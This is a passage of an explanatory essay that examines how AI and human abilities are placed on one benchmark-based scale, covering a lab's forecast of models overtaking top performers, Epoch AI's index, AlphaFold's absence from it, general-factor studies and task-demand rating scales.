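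The table leaves out eight of the paper's 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. The lab removed them because, compared with technical tests, they are easy for people and hard for AI. However, the lab still lists a TriviaQA score of 79.7% among the results for average people, so that group has either two or three scores, depending on whether TriviaQA counts.

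When the lab kept all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The method infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models do on it, so a puzzle that most models fail counts as hard even if a child can solve it. Average people had mostly taken tests of this kind. On VPCT, which asks about simple physical scenes, three volunteers scored 100%. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the ability the formula estimates, and only a penalty on extreme values keeps the estimate finite. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests and did badly on them.

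Missing data explains part of the reversal. In a further experiment, the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should have. The lab suspects missing data also causes the remaining error, because average people have no scores on the hardest tests.

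More data would put the human groups in the right order, but it would not fix the scale. Even if every person and model took every benchmark, ordinary people would still beat many models on the puzzles and lose to them on the science questions. A single ability score for each test-taker cannot reproduce both results, because the formula favours the same test-taker on every benchmark.

Removing the eight benchmarks avoids this conflict and gives a sensible comparison on technical questions, but it also removes much of the evidence that people are better than models at anything. The dates on which models "passed" each group therefore depend on a choice that favours the models.

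### The forecast for top performers

The lab extended the trend in the best models' abilities and forecast that they would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval does not include uncertainty about the top performers' level. On the lab's scale, models need to gain about 0.8 units a year to meet the October 2027 date. If both top performers had scored 95% instead of 90%, their level would be about 0.7 units higher, assuming slopes of 1, and the forecast date would be nearly a year later.

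The lab and Epoch AI use different units, so checking the forecast against later models requires a conversion. Claude 3 Opus scores about 1.54 on the lab's scale and 126.5 in Epoch AI's table, while GPT-5 scores 2.81 and 150.

points per unit = (150 − 126.5) ÷ (2.81 − 1.54) = 18.5

top performers = 150 + 18.5 × (4.53 − 2.81) ≈ 182

If the best model's score had risen in a straight line from GPT-5's in August 2025 towards 182 in October 2027, it would have been about 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, nearly five months ahead of that line but still below the top performers' level. If progress continued at the forecast rate, models would reach that level in about May or June 2027.

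The conversion is rough, partly because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results. Its table lists GPT-4 at 126, but Globaia's later chart shows 122. If Claude 3 Opus moved down by the same amount, the top performers' level would be about 187 and the lead would shrink to about two months. Progress has therefore been at least as fast as the lab expected.

The forecast also combines abilities that are improving at very different rates. AI had already beaten the best student programmers at the 2025 ICPC final, but in November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A single date for overtaking top performers is therefore too late for contest programming and has no clear meaning for the work Epoch AI's employees do.

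### Why AlphaFold has no place on the scale

AlphaFold has taken none of the benchmarks in the index, so nothing links its results to those of the other systems. For structure predictors and the tests they take, someone could add 10 to every ability and every difficulty:

(C + 10) − (D + 10) = C − D

No expected score would change, so the data cannot show whether AlphaFold belongs above GPT-5 or below the weakest chatbot. The same method could produce a separate scale for structure predictors, but its numbers would not be comparable to those in the index.

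Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability. AlphaFold would therefore still be excluded if it were given a zero on every language benchmark.

A protein test that language models had also taken would provide a link. On the CASP16 proteins that Liu and colleagues used, the structure predictor ESMFold averaged 0.75 out of 1 and the chat model GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.22. Treating these as ordinary benchmark scores with a slope of 1, and running the formula backwards with the natural logarithm, ln:

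ESMFold: ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.1 units above the test's difficulty

GPT-6.1 Sol: ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78) = −1.3, or 1.3 units below it

By this formula, ESMFold would be 2.4 units more capable than GPT-6.1 Sol, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though ESMFold cannot answer a question in English. Success on a hard test counts as evidence that a system would also succeed on easier ones, which is often true of language models but not of a program that does only one task.

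Epoch AI's index can include specialised language models, though they sometimes score low. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, and Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size, were released on the same day in November 2023. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek Coder a score of 96 and Yi a score of 117, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A system can have a cybersecurity score without a general one if it has been tested on enough cybersecurity benchmarks. The software engineering index suits claims about coding agents better than the general index does, but it compares models with one another, not with programmers.

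### One ability or several?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but they use one for simplicity. It works fairly well for language models, explaining an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse on GeoBench, where Gemini models do better. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Burnham, who found a second dimension in nearly the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

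Psychologists have asked a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, g, to explain the pattern. Researchers often estimate its strength with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation. In people, this combination, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

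In language models the share is usually higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also analyzes 19 models on five benchmarks and finds a share of 90%. Some of that arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. With the time trend removed, the share was 77%.

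The "fall" in the title refers to the same share dropping from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. The paper attributes this to companies specialising their models in different ways. But each period has only seven models with complete scores. The later models also had higher average scores (80% compared with 59%), which leaves less room for differences in overall ability. When those differences are small, the general factor explains less of the remaining variation, even if no company has specialised its models. The paper's statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any period.

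The paper also argues that strength in one area comes at the expense of another, because most benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed. Much of this is arithmetic. A student who is better at mathematics than their own average must be worse than that average at something else. For five tests with nearly equal weights, the leftover correlations should average about:

−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

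The paper reports an average correlation of −0.24. This average is not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern of individual correlations may still be informative. After the general factor is removed, scores on the hardest mathematics and science tests are positively correlated, as are scores on simple arithmetic and coding.

A strong general factor (g) does not prove that a single ability causes it. Language models could do well on the same tests partly because they learn from much of the same text. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that criticisms of g in people apply equally to AI, and that researchers who borrow the idea also adopt assumptions about which abilities matter.

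These studies support using one number to compare language models with one another. They provide little evidence about a scale that includes people or AlphaFold, because neither was in the samples. People and language models may each have their own general factor, but different tests are hard for the two groups, as the eight removed benchmarks show.

### Rating what each task demands

Researchers can rate each question by what it requires, instead of inferring its difficulty from how models perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or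 above".

GPT-4o used written guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A logic puzzle about overlapping categories, for example, might be rated level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, based on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but copying the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower that figure below 40%. The ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. The estimate also uses only the model's own results, so adding other models to the comparison does not change it.

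A model's abilities form a profile, which can explain individual failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that predictions based on the 18 scales were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on tasks they had not encountered. It also notes that one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning and other abilities.

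The underlying list of abilities is meant to apply to people as well as machines, so a human group could also have a profile, with puzzles and science questions counting towards different scales. Testers could keep the puzzles and still get a sensible result, but they would still need people to attempt them.

A profile does not depend on sharing tests with other systems, but the first version of the scales covers only text, so AlphaFold cannot attempt the questions. Rating protein prediction on the existing scales would also give misleading results. Predicting a difficult structure would presumably demand a great deal of scientific knowledge and spatial reasoning from a person. AlphaFold can do it but would fail every easier question about science or space. Its success rate would therefore rise with difficulty instead of falling, and the 50% point would no longer measure ability.

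Zhou and colleagues designed their method so that others can add scales, and one for protein structure would work better. Level 1 could be a single protein with a close relative whose structure is known. Unfamiliar proteins and ordinary complexes could be at higher levels, with antibody complexes near the top. Raters could judge much of a target's difficulty by searching databases for related proteins. AlphaFold's ability would be the level at which half its predictions reached a chosen accuracy. Judging by CASP16, AlphaFold 3 would probably be around the level of ordinary complexes, while chat models without tools would be near zero.

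Separate scales for each ability would describe AlphaFold well, with one high number and blanks on the others. They would still not rank AlphaFold against a general model, because level 4 for protein structure need not be as impressive as level 4 for logic.
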